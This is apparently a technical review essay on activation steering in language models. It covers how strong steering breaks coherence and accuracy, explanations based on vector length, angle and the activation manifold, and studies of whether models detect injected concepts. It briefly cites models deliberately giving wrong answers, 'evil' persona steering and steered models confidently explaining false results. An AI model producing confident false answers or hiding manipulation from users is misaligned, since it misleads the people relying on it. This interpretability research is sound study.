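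A steered model that stops early can leave almost no text. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B at several strengths. At the highest strength, one answer began with a line break and the markers that end a text. At a lower strength, the answer to the same prompt began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. A judge model scored both answers about 0 out of 100 for coherence.

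Invented facts are harder to spot than repetitive text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarize chats, news articles and scientific papers, and steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. As steering got stronger, the models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, and only later fell into loops of words associated with it. Sentiment steering was much more likely to produce invented facts than readability steering. That makes sense, because a model can simplify an article's wording without changing the facts, but to make a summary of a neutral article cheerful, it has to add cheerful events that the article doesn't contain.

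A model can also stray from the topic of the prompt. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several endings. With a feature for awareness of gender bias steered at a factor of 5, it gave one ending and a comment on women in nursing. At a factor of 12, it never completed the sentence and instead wrote, still mostly grammatically, about men becoming elementary school teachers.

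In word salad, even individual words stop making sense. Wei and colleagues' model fused parts of Captain MacWhirr's name with other words, as in "MacWhirlights". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 switched to Chinese under steering.

Some of these failures also occur without steering. Wei and colleagues had a model continue its story from its own earlier output, and a judge flagged 50% of passages as degenerate without steering and 65% with ordinary steering. Many flagged passages had departed from the story. For example, one put the chief mate in knee-deep snow during a voyage across the South China Sea. A failure rate under steering is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same model and task at strength zero.

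### From the Golden Gate Bridge to the Eiffel Tower

In the best-known example of strong steering, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. The same week, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a public version whose replies kept returning to the bridge. These examples showed that a model could still write readable text with a feature far above its observed range, but they didn't measure how much its other abilities had declined.

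In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, most of them related to social bias and politics, and tested its general knowledge (MMLU) and its answers to medical questions (PubMedQA) at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was about the same for all 29 features.

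The study's factors are probably also multiples of each feature's maximum, since it refers to the earlier paper for details of the method. If so, the bridge feature's setting of 10 was twice the limit of the usable range. But the bridge feature was not among the 29 features tested, so these tests don't show how much that setting damaged the model's knowledge.

Louapre tried to reproduce the demo with an open model by adding the Eiffel Tower vector at layer 15. He had a judge score answers to 50 prompts from 0 to 2 on three criteria: mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. Below a coefficient of 5, the model behaved almost normally and did not mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more and more, while the other two scores fell abruptly. Above 10, the answers turned to gibberish and no longer mentioned the tower.

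The best coefficient was 8.5, which gave the highest harmonic mean of the three scores. That mean is zero if any one score is zero. In a larger test on 400 prompts, this setting scored 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model that was simply told to mention the tower scored 1.55 for fluency, so even the best steering strength gave only about half that fluency.

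### Every study draws the line somewhere else

Researchers have no standard definition of a broken answer. Wang and colleagues raised the strength of each feature in GPT-4o as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) accepts a strength if no more than 25% of the model's turns fail its checks. A turn fails if it has fewer than four words, if more than half of its three-word sequences are repeats, or if it uses fewer than five different words per 20. A model that breaks down in one answer out of five could therefore be within the second limit but over the first.

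The same paper also requires the steered text to have moved in the intended direction. To check this, the researchers run the text through the unsteered model and measure its activations. The strongest setting they chose for OLMo 2 32B was a dose ratio of 0.30.

Cao and colleagues count an answer as coherent if a judge gives it more than 50 out of 100. Wei and colleagues required each combination of layer and strength to average more than 2.5 on a five-point scale. That threshold is lenient, since a 2 means frequently disjointed or confusing. The settings they finally used averaged 3.5, while Conrad's own prose scored 4.91.

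In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) kept their coefficients between −10 and 10 because two Llama 3 models produced gibberish beyond that range. Steering stopped producing the intended effect at smaller coefficients, about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 6 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

| Study | Model | Layer | Unit | Last usable strength | Measure of quality |
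|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | Multiple of the feature's maximum | 10 used; nonsense near 100 | Example answers |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | Steering factor | 5 | Accuracy on two knowledge tests |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 15 | Raw coefficient | 2 | Target behaviour in multiple-choice answers |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 29 | Raw coefficient | 6 | Target behaviour in multiple-choice answers |
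| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Middle | Relative strength | Set for each feature | At most 10% of answers incoherent |
| Louapre | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | Length of the added vector | 8.5 (relative strength about 0.5) | Judge's scores on three criteria |
| Braun and colleagues | 13 models | Middle to late | Raw coefficient | 2, or 1 for toxicity | Repetition, perplexity, match with reference summaries |
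| Wei and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Each of 28 in turn | Relative strength | Varied by layer; 0.05 to 0.5 tested | Average coherence above 2.5 out of 5 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | 0 to 15 together | Raw coefficient | At least 1, below 3 | Coherence above 50 out of 100 |

The numbers in the fifth column are not a ranking, because they use different units, most of which can't be converted into one another. Some limits also depend on which strengths researchers tested. Braun and colleagues, for example, tested 2 and then 5, so the summaries may have held up at 3 or 4.

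Perplexity is a risky measure of quality here because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore gets a low score, which counts as good. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* used a separate language model to measure the perplexity of steered text, and some Gemma 3 models got good scores at high strength because they were repeating themselves. For the base version of Gemma 2 2B, perplexity fell from 29.8 to 5.0 when the strength rose tenfold. The paper counts this as well-controlled steering, but such a large fall could also indicate repetition.

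### Sudden for one answer, gradual for the average

Cao and colleagues found that coherence fell steeply between strengths 1 and 5. All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and four at strength 5. The average coherence score fell from 94 at strength 1 to 26 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. They tested just five strengths and caution that the results do not establish a phase transition, meaning a sudden switch at a critical value.

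Other results differ on whether breakdown is abrupt or gradual. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* describes the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B as abrupt. Braun and colleagues saw quality decline gradually when they steered for most properties but steeply for toxicity, where models often ended up repeating toxic keywords in a loop. They suspect the decline was steeper because steering toward toxicity had to override the models' safety training.

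Differences between prompts can explain much of this disagreement. When Louapre asked his model "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a readable answer that mentioned the tower. If the answers to ten prompts each become incoherent suddenly, but at coefficients spread evenly from 7 to 12, the share of coherent answers will decline gradually over that range.

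*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. Suppose at least one example needs more strength to reach the target than the largest strength at which every output stays coherent. The paper states as a proposition that no fixed strength can then reach the target on every example without breaking at least one output. In its experiments, the outputs that already leaned towards the target broke first, because a strength high enough for resistant examples pushed them past it.

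Breakdown can also worsen within a single answer, because each bad token becomes part of the context for the next. Wei and colleagues gave their unsteered model ten passages of a story and checked the passage it wrote next. That passage was clean in 82% of cases when the first ten were clean, but in only 28% when they were degenerate. A push that causes one short loop could therefore ruin the rest of a long answer.

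This may be why *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found that steering only the early tokens led to fewer collapses while preserving the intended effect. But when Cao and colleagues steered only the prompt and the first tokens of the answer, most answers at strength 3 were still incoherent.

The coefficient at which a model starts to loop also depends partly on the sampling settings. Louapre made sampling less random and penalized tokens that had already appeared. Together, these changes reduced repetition and improved fluency without weakening the Eiffel Tower theme.

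### Where the vector goes and which way it points

Wei and colleagues tested all 28 layers of their model at eight relative strengths, which makes the layers easier to compare than a fixed coefficient would. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence also got worse there. In the most extreme cases, the judge refused to rate any of the output. If the output stays coherent when a layer is steered strongly, steering that layer may simply have little effect.

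Steering several layers at once pushes the activations further than steering one layer with the same coefficient. Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of the first 16 layers, and the residual stream carries all of them forward. If the 16 vectors were equally long, their sum would be 16 times as long as one vector if they all pointed the same way, and four times as long if they were all at right angles to each other.

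The same model stayed coherent at strength 3 when the vectors came from a copy fine-tuned on secure code and were added only at layers 22 to 25. All 313 answers passed the coherence threshold. The vectors, the depth and the number of layers all differed from the first experiment, so the comparison can't show which of these changes kept the model coherent.

Some concepts break a model sooner than others, as toxicity did in the summaries, and the same vector can do more damage when added than when subtracted. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* found both patterns. Anthropic's 29 features seem to be an exception, since they all had about the same usable range. But they came from a single autoencoder and mostly covered related subjects, and the nine factors tested were too far apart to reveal small differences.

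How researchers build the vector also affects how fast coherence falls. Hao and colleagues found that it fell considerably faster with vectors made from a single pair of descriptions than with vectors averaged over many examples. Their explanation is that averaging removes unrelated features, so less of the push goes in unintended directions.

Hao et al. and Braun et al. both found that larger models stayed coherent at higher coefficients. But they used raw coefficients, so some of the advantage could be because the vector was shorter relative to the larger model's activations.

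### Fluent text can already be less accurate

Hao and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model stayed coherent at higher coefficients than their 8-billion-parameter model, but it lost more knowledge. At a coefficient of 2, with vectors made from at least five examples, the larger model's MMLU score fell by 7% to 14% relative to the unsteered model, while the smaller model's rose by 2% to 4%. With a vector made from a single example, the larger model's score fell by 60% and the smaller model's by 31%. A coefficient of 2 was well within the larger model's usable range in the table, so a study that measured only coherence and the target behaviour would have missed the loss.

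A steered model can make mistakes while still writing fluently. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum and showed Claude 3 Sonnet a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. When they clamped a feature for code errors to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a program that had no bug. The researchers intended these wrong answers, but a user who didn't know about the steering would see only a confident explanation.

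Most coherence tests would pass such answers. Cao and colleagues say that their score does not measure factual correctness. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers AI agents that work through a command line, defines collapse even more narrowly. An agent collapses only if it repeats a sentence or phrase at least three times, or breaks off mid-sentence and never recovers. The paper's judge has instructions to ignore contradictions and incoherence.

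Accuracy tests can detect damage at much lower strengths. Jones found that Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate at multiplication when the added vector exceeded 1% of the typical activation length, about a fiftieth of the relative strength Louapre settled on for the Eiffel Tower. The models and vectors were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but one wrong digit makes a multiplication answer wrong, while an answer about the Eiffel Tower can contain many small errors before a judge marks it down.

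## Is the damage due to size, to angle or to leaving the natural distribution?

Length alone explains little of the damage. Turning an activation towards a concept does much more harm than lengthening it, seemingly in part because the turned activation is unlike any that ordinary inputs produce. None of the experiments below cleanly separates the effect of the angle from the effect of leaving the natural distribution.

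### What each explanation predicts

Adding a steering vector turns the activation towards the steering direction and usually makes it longer. It can also produce a combination of values that the later layers never received in training. To find out which of these changes damages the model, researchers have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | Turn the activation, keep its length | Change only the length | Move the activation back towards ordinary ones, at the same length and angle |
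|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No damage | Damage grows with length | No benefit |
| Angle | Same damage as plain addition | No change | No benefit |
| Unnatural state | Most of the damage remains | Damage grows as the length becomes unusual in either direction | Less damage |

The size explanation starts at a disadvantage, because normalization removes an activation's length before the next block reads it.

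### Turning does more damage than lengthening

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, ran the first two tests. They write a steered activation as

y = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

where r is the original length, v the steering direction and u the direction of the remainder, meaning whatever in the activation is at right angles to v. Both v and u have length 1. The number γ is the cosine between the steered activation and v, so it sets the angle, and β multiplies the length.

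They first checked whether length carries any information about the concept. On four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment, they trained one probe on ordinary activations, another on activations rescaled to length 1 and a third on the length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the first two probes scored within one percentage point of each other. On movie-review sentences in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, they scored 92.5% and 92.4%. The probes trained on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. These concepts can therefore be read from direction, but this result doesn't show whether an unusual length harms the text.

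To answer that, they compared six ways of steering:

| Method | Keeps the length? | Same cosine on every token? |
|---|---|---|
| Add αv | No | No |
| Add αv, then restore the length | Yes | No |
| Add αv, choosing α for each token to reach γ | No | Yes |
| Rotate each token to γ | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate each token by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotate each token to γ, then multiply its length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

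The activation from the earlier worked example has length 50 and a projection of 2. Addition and rotation can both bring it to γ = 0.7, and the resulting vectors point in the same direction but differ in length. Addition needs α ≈ 47 and produces a vector of length 70, in which the remainder keeps its old length of about 50. Rotation keeps the vector's length at 50 and shrinks the remainder to about 36.

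Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at large γ, rotation gave much higher perplexity than addition matched to the same cosine, and lower scores on the MMLU knowledge test. They tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering each one three quarters of the way through the network. If size caused the damage, rotation should have done less harm than addition, because it doesn't change the activation's size.

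They then held the direction fixed and varied only β. The table shows average perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value. The second column is the relative strength η that would produce the same cosine if the steering vector were perpendicular to the activation.

| γ | Equivalent η | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
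| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At the strongest rotation, a vector 20% longer than the original (β = 1.2) gave the lowest perplexity of the four lengths tested in all 70 comparisons, so keeping the original length did not minimize the damage. The effect on the concept varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. The best length may be greater still, since no β above 1.2 was tested.

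But the improvement is modest, because a model whose perplexity is 83 times normal is still unusable. Perplexity rises almost 140-fold down the β = 1 column but changes only about threefold across the bottom row. This comparison may understate the effect of length a little, since length varied only from 0.9 to 1.2, but nothing in the table suggests that longer vectors break these models.

Extra length may help by diluting the later layers' response to an unfamiliar direction. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little room left for other information, but that can't be quite right for the next block, which receives the same normalized vector whatever β is. The difference must arise afterwards. Each later block adds an output of about the same size to a longer stream, so its output makes up a smaller share of the stream, which would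 help if the later layers respond badly to the unfamiliar direction. This account is an inference from the architecture, and it fits the unnatural-state explanation better than the other two.

Plain addition gave nearly the same results with and without restored length, although those two methods also differ only in length. Rotating every token by a fixed angle did far worse than addition with restored length, although both keep the length. The attention sink at the first token may be responsible, because a rotation turns that token's enormous activation as far as any other, while an added vector turns it less. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the standard deviation of activation length was 140% of the mean across all prompt tokens, but only 8% across the last tokens of different prompts. Some of the damage in the table may therefore come from rotating the first token. Repeating the sweep without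 steering that token would show whether it does.

### Damage at a fixed length and a fixed cosine

An experiment in the same paper's appendix is close to the reverse of the third test. Aparin and Gaintseva kept the length and the cosine with v constant and rotated only the remainder u, by up to 0.2 radians (about 11°). Perplexity rose by 5% to 6% at 0.1 radians and by 22% to 23% at 0.2 radians, and MMLU accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point. Neither the length nor the cosine with the concept changed, so neither can have caused the harm.

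Comparing the turns by direction weakens this apparent support for the unnatural-state explanation. Turning u towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, while turning it towards random directions raised it by 15% to 21%. If leaving the natural region were the problem, turning towards the high-variance directions should do less harm, because ordinary activations are already spread out that way. A simpler explanation is that these directions hold information about the prompt that later layers use, and the turn overwrites it. But there were only two cases of each kind, so I would not rely heavily on the comparison.

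### Moving steered activations back towards ordinary ones

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tried to repair steered activations directly. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. In training, it receives a real activation z mixed with random noise ε,

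z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the real activation to the noise. Following that prediction backwards in small steps turns noise into something that resembles a real activation. Steering with it works like this:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation as usual.
2. Standardize every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Mix the result half and half with random noise (t = 0.5).
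4. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model.
5. Undo the standardization and pass the activation on to the next layer.

The noise obscures the details of the steered activation, and the diffusion model fills them in with values typical of real activations. This should remove odd combinations of values but preserve a strong push towards a concept.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge scored the outputs for concept and fluency. Across a range of steering coefficients, denoising made the text more fluent at the same concept score. In one example, a model steered towards scientific testing kept repeating "the determination of the method". With denoising, it wrote a readable sentence about an association for testing methods. Denoising gave a similar gain for three personas, one of them "evil",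 in the instruction-tuned version of the model. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

One objection is that denoising simply weakens the push, and it very probably does. If ordinary activations followed a normal distribution along the steering direction, with standard deviation σ in standardized units, a perfect denoiser starting from half noise would keep, on average, a share of σ/√(σ² + 1) of the push. That is 95% for σ = 3, 71% for σ = 1 and 10% for σ = 0.1. The published examples for the evil persona also suggest weakening, since a coefficient of 3 with denoising matched the fluency of a coefficient of 2 without it.

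However, a weaker push can't explain the main result. It would make the text more fluent but express less of the concept, just as lowering the coefficient does. Luo and colleagues compared curves of concept against fluency, and denoising moved the curve outwards, giving more of the concept at the same fluency. Denoising must have removed something that harmed the text more than it helped the concept, and unnatural combinations of values are a good candidate. Diffusion models that had learned the distribution of activations better also improved steering more, as this explanation predicts.

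Other explanations are possible. Fresh noise on every token might break up repetitive loops by itself, which a run with noise but no denoising would test. The diffusion model also processes each token without context and loses some information even from unsteered activations. The repair is only partial, since the two evil examples matched at a fluency of 34 out of 100, which is poor text.

### A straight path through a curved set of states

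*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that an unnatural state can do harm without a large value. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. The seven points lie in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through them.

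Steering from Tuesday to Friday meant replacing the model's activation with points along a path between the two days. Linear steering follows a straight line, while manifold steering follows the fitted curve through Wednesday and Thursday. If the days lay on an ideal circle of radius 1, the line's midpoint would be only 0.22 from the centre and would not correspond to any particular day.

Along the curve, the model's answer moved smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output distribution p was from the nearest natural one q with

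−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when the two are identical. Averaged along the path, this distance was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For comparison, an even split between two days is only 0.35 away from complete confidence in one of them, so the straight path did more than blend its two endpoints. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios.

Size can't be the cause here, because no point on a straight line between two activations has a larger norm than both endpoints. Each feature also stays between its values at the endpoints, so only the combination of values is new.

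For the same reason, we can learn little about large coefficients from the experiment. It steers between natural states, whereas strong steering goes past them. Moving further around the loop leads back to Tuesday, not to a stronger version of Friday. If a concept's natural states lay along a straight line, the fitted path would match that line up to the last natural state but could not guide steering beyond it.

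Curved concepts of this kind may also be special cases. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of numbers whose average lay between 300 and 700. A fitted path kept the predictions closer to the intended distribution than a straight one did, but such averages form an ordered scale, just as ages do. Wurgaft and colleagues say that they tested simple concepts whose values appear directly as the next word, and that they have yet to test refusal and sycophancy, which are the concepts people most often want to steer.

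### When "off the manifold" explains nothing

According to the manifold explanation, a steered model fails because its activation has left the region that ordinary inputs occupy. The explanation becomes circular if the failure is the only sign that the activation has left. *A Coin Flip Per Token*, for example, treats worse perplexity and more repetition as signs that generation has left the manifold. Xu and colleagues likewise never measure how far their steered activations are from the manifold. They infer the distance by fitting constants to the same preference and utility curves that it is supposed to explain.

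Manifold steering partly avoids this problem, because Wurgaft and colleagues fit their curve to activations before they steer anything. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the model's output move naturally from day to day. The resulting path followed the fitted curve much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). But their score is higher when outputs resemble unsteered ones, so an even split between Tuesday and Friday counts as a fault only because no ordinary question produces it.

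Leaving the manifold also doesn't by itself explain why strong steering fails. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) cites a result that steering moves activations to points that almost surely no prompt produces. This is true of gentle steering too, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while a steering vector can have any magnitude. If harmless steering also leaves the manifold, the explanation must be how far or in what direction the activation leaves it.

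Tan and colleagues' experiment shows that steering can work well even in an unusual direction. They started with models that deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions, and computed a steering direction from 40 correct answers. Steering raised average accuracy from 5% to 85%, close to the honest models' 92%. Yet the steering directions were nearly at right angles to the natural difference between honest and dishonest activations, with a median cosine of 0.05. They did not measure how far the steered activations were from ordinary ones, but steering evidently worked without making activations resemble honest ones along the natural direction.

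When researchers do measure an activation's distance from the natural distribution, it is also a poor guide to the damage. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce unnatural activations, some of them harmless. If a later layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and the added vector d satisfies Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh, and the layer's output stays the same however long d is. An equally unnatural activation can be harmful if it switches on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use.

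Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such hidden parts into four language models. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had succeeded by the wrong route. They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these interventions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task and never above 0.62 on any task. If anything, the interventions that used a hidden pathway were closer to natural activations than the others.

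Liu and Chen got much better results with a test on later layers, which forced neurons back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but much worse on most models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. They studied wrong mechanisms, not broken text, so the result applies to steering only by analogy. Still, it suggests looking at how an unusual activation affects later layers rather than how unusual it is at the layer where someone changed it.

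Simple checks of naturalness can also be too easy to pass. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations in Gemma 3 with the originals, and reports cosines above 0.99 and lengths within about 10%. This check isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the output. But 90% of pairs of natural activations had cosines between 0.997 and 1.000, so 0.99 is weaker evidence of naturalness than it sounds. When all activations share a few enormous values, their cosines are close to 1 even if everything else about them differs. The paper's stronger argument is that similar shifts at different tokens had very different effects, which general disruption would not produce.

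A fourth explanation is that later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses second derivatives to find directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector causes large and erratic changes in behaviour. Steering along them reversed the intended effect in all 36 conditions tested, at rates of 53% to 100%. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the part of a steering vector that diverts attention away from the tokens the model was attending to. This barely changed the vector's length and kept over 95% of the steering effect, so the part that disturbed attention was a small fraction of the vector. Measuring the size of the push or its distance from the manifold would not have revealed the problem in either case.

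### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test could combine existing methods from different papers. An experimenter could steer an activation to a fixed cosine with the concept, say γ = 0.5, and make three versions of it with the same length. The first keeps its original remainder u. The second takes its remainder from the denoised activation. The third rotates the original remainder by the same angle as the denoiser did, but in a random direction. Because all three have the same length and cosine, denoising can't help by weakening the steering.

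Before generating any text, an experiment should measure how typical each version is, using a method that played no part in creating it, such as the distance to the nearest activations in a fresh sample. It should then test accuracy as well as fluency, leave the first token unsteered, and include a concept such as refusal that has no known loop. Repeating everything with lengths from half to twice the original would test the size explanation more fairly than a range of 0.9 to 1.2.

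If the denoised version is both the most typical and the most accurate, leaving the natural distribution causes damage that length and angle don't explain. If the original remainder is the most accurate, the information it holds about the prompt matters more than being typical. If all three fail equally, the angle causes the damage, and only a weaker push can reduce it at that layer.

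## Can models notice or counteract abnormal internal values?

Some models can sometimes notice or counteract abnormal internal values. Several report a change when researchers add a concept's vector to their activations, and rarely report one otherwise. One large model also occasionally breaks off an off-topic answer and returns to the question while researchers are still steering its activations. Both effects are most common at moderate steering strengths.

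### Asking a model about an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect changes to their activations, using a method called concept injection. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer, and in others he added nothing. "Detect" here means only that the model's answer depends on whether a vector is present.

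An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept and did so before mentioning that concept in any other way. Without the last condition, a steered model could infer the concept from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injection, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

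The model detected injected concepts best at strengths 2 and 4 (raw coefficients). At weaker settings, it usually reported no injection, and it missed some concepts even at strengths at which it detected others. At stronger settings, the injected concept dominated the answer. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at the highest strengths it wrote garbled text.

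A vector can also affect a model's text without changing whether the model reports detecting a thought. With the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting one but added that the ocean remained calm.

### Is it only a bias towards "yes"?

A disturbance might make "yes" a more likely answer to any question, which can explain all of the apparent detection in small models. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, repeated the yes-or-no test on Llama 3.1 8B. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97% accuracy. But the injections raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the injection question and by 3.22 on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. "No" had started 3.96 ahead, so on average the model still preferred it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning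 (IFT)* (2026) also attributes the apparent detection in small models to a general shift towards "yes".

In Opus 4.1, Lindsey found no such shift on unrelated questions. Those questions have firm answers, though, and a model's answer to an odd question about its own states may be easier to change. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) therefore used stranger control questions, mainly on Qwen3-235B. While injecting a concept, they asked the model whether another model had received a thought, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

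At many layers, the model said "yes" about another model as often as about itself, so its reports at those layers are not evidence of self-monitoring. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed about the cow in 16%, but it reported an injected thought more often than either. A bias towards "yes" therefore explains some of this model's reports, but not all.

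Other tests replace the yes-or-no question with a choice between sentences. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It chose correctly in up to 88% of trials, against 10% for guessing. When they added a vector to two sentences at strengths 3 and 7, it identified the stronger one 83% of the time. The model could therefore locate a disturbance and compare the strengths of two, even though its "yes" answers carried no information about the injection.

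This ability disappeared when the vector was injected after about layer 10. This may be partly because a vector of fixed length has a weaker effect in later layers. That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy was no better than chance even with a vector of length 20 at layer 20, which is roughly as long as a typical activation there.

### Size, direction or meaning?

Models respond to more than the size of a change, since they locate concept vectors much more accurately than random vectors of the same length. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a concept vector to change one of ten tokens in a prompt, then had the model name the changed token or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't rely on earlier words in its own answer. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the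 right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, which is possible because "none" counted as wrong.

Those averages are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary test. The models also named a token in 11% to 37% of trials in which nothing had changed.

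*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones. The model never reported an injection when there was none. Opus 4.1 began to detect random vectors only when they had the same length as a concept vector at strength 8, and it then detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

Differences in vector length don't explain why models detect some injected concepts and miss others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, with 100 trials each. The average detection rate was 38%, but the model never detected 63 of the concepts, including silk, and detected 55 at least 90% of the time, including garlic, which it detected in every trial. Concepts with longer vectors had, if anything, slightly lower detection rates (a rank correlation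 of −0.15). Lengthening a single concept's vector can still make the model notice it, so some minimum length is necessary but not sufficient.

Direction matters more, although no single direction determines the outcome. Macar and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors of successful and failed concepts. When they replaced a successful concept's component along this difference with a failed concept's, detection fell from 66% to 39%. When they kept that component and replaced the rest, detection fell to 44%.

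They also took pairs of successful concepts A and B and injected both A − B and B − A. The model detected both in 23% of pairs, whereas a detector that measured the projection onto one direction could respond to at most one of the two. Lindsey likewise found that the negative of a concept vector worked about as well as the original at strength 4.

Detection mostly doesn't depend on identifying the concept. When Qwen3-235B reported a thought but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also tried injecting the concept only during the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. With continuous injection, correct names tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. These results suggest that the model often names the concept because it is being steered to talk about it.

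In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept in only 3.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts, compared with 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B named it more often when asked about its thoughts, so its answers to that question may have used some information about the concept.

The evidence fits a detector that responds to many meaningful directions but usually doesn't identify them. Such a detector would not respond to all unusual activations, because models mostly miss random vectors, which also make activations unusual. They may miss them because later layers respond too little to random directions, as in the experiments on activation plateaus.

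### How the signal reaches the answer

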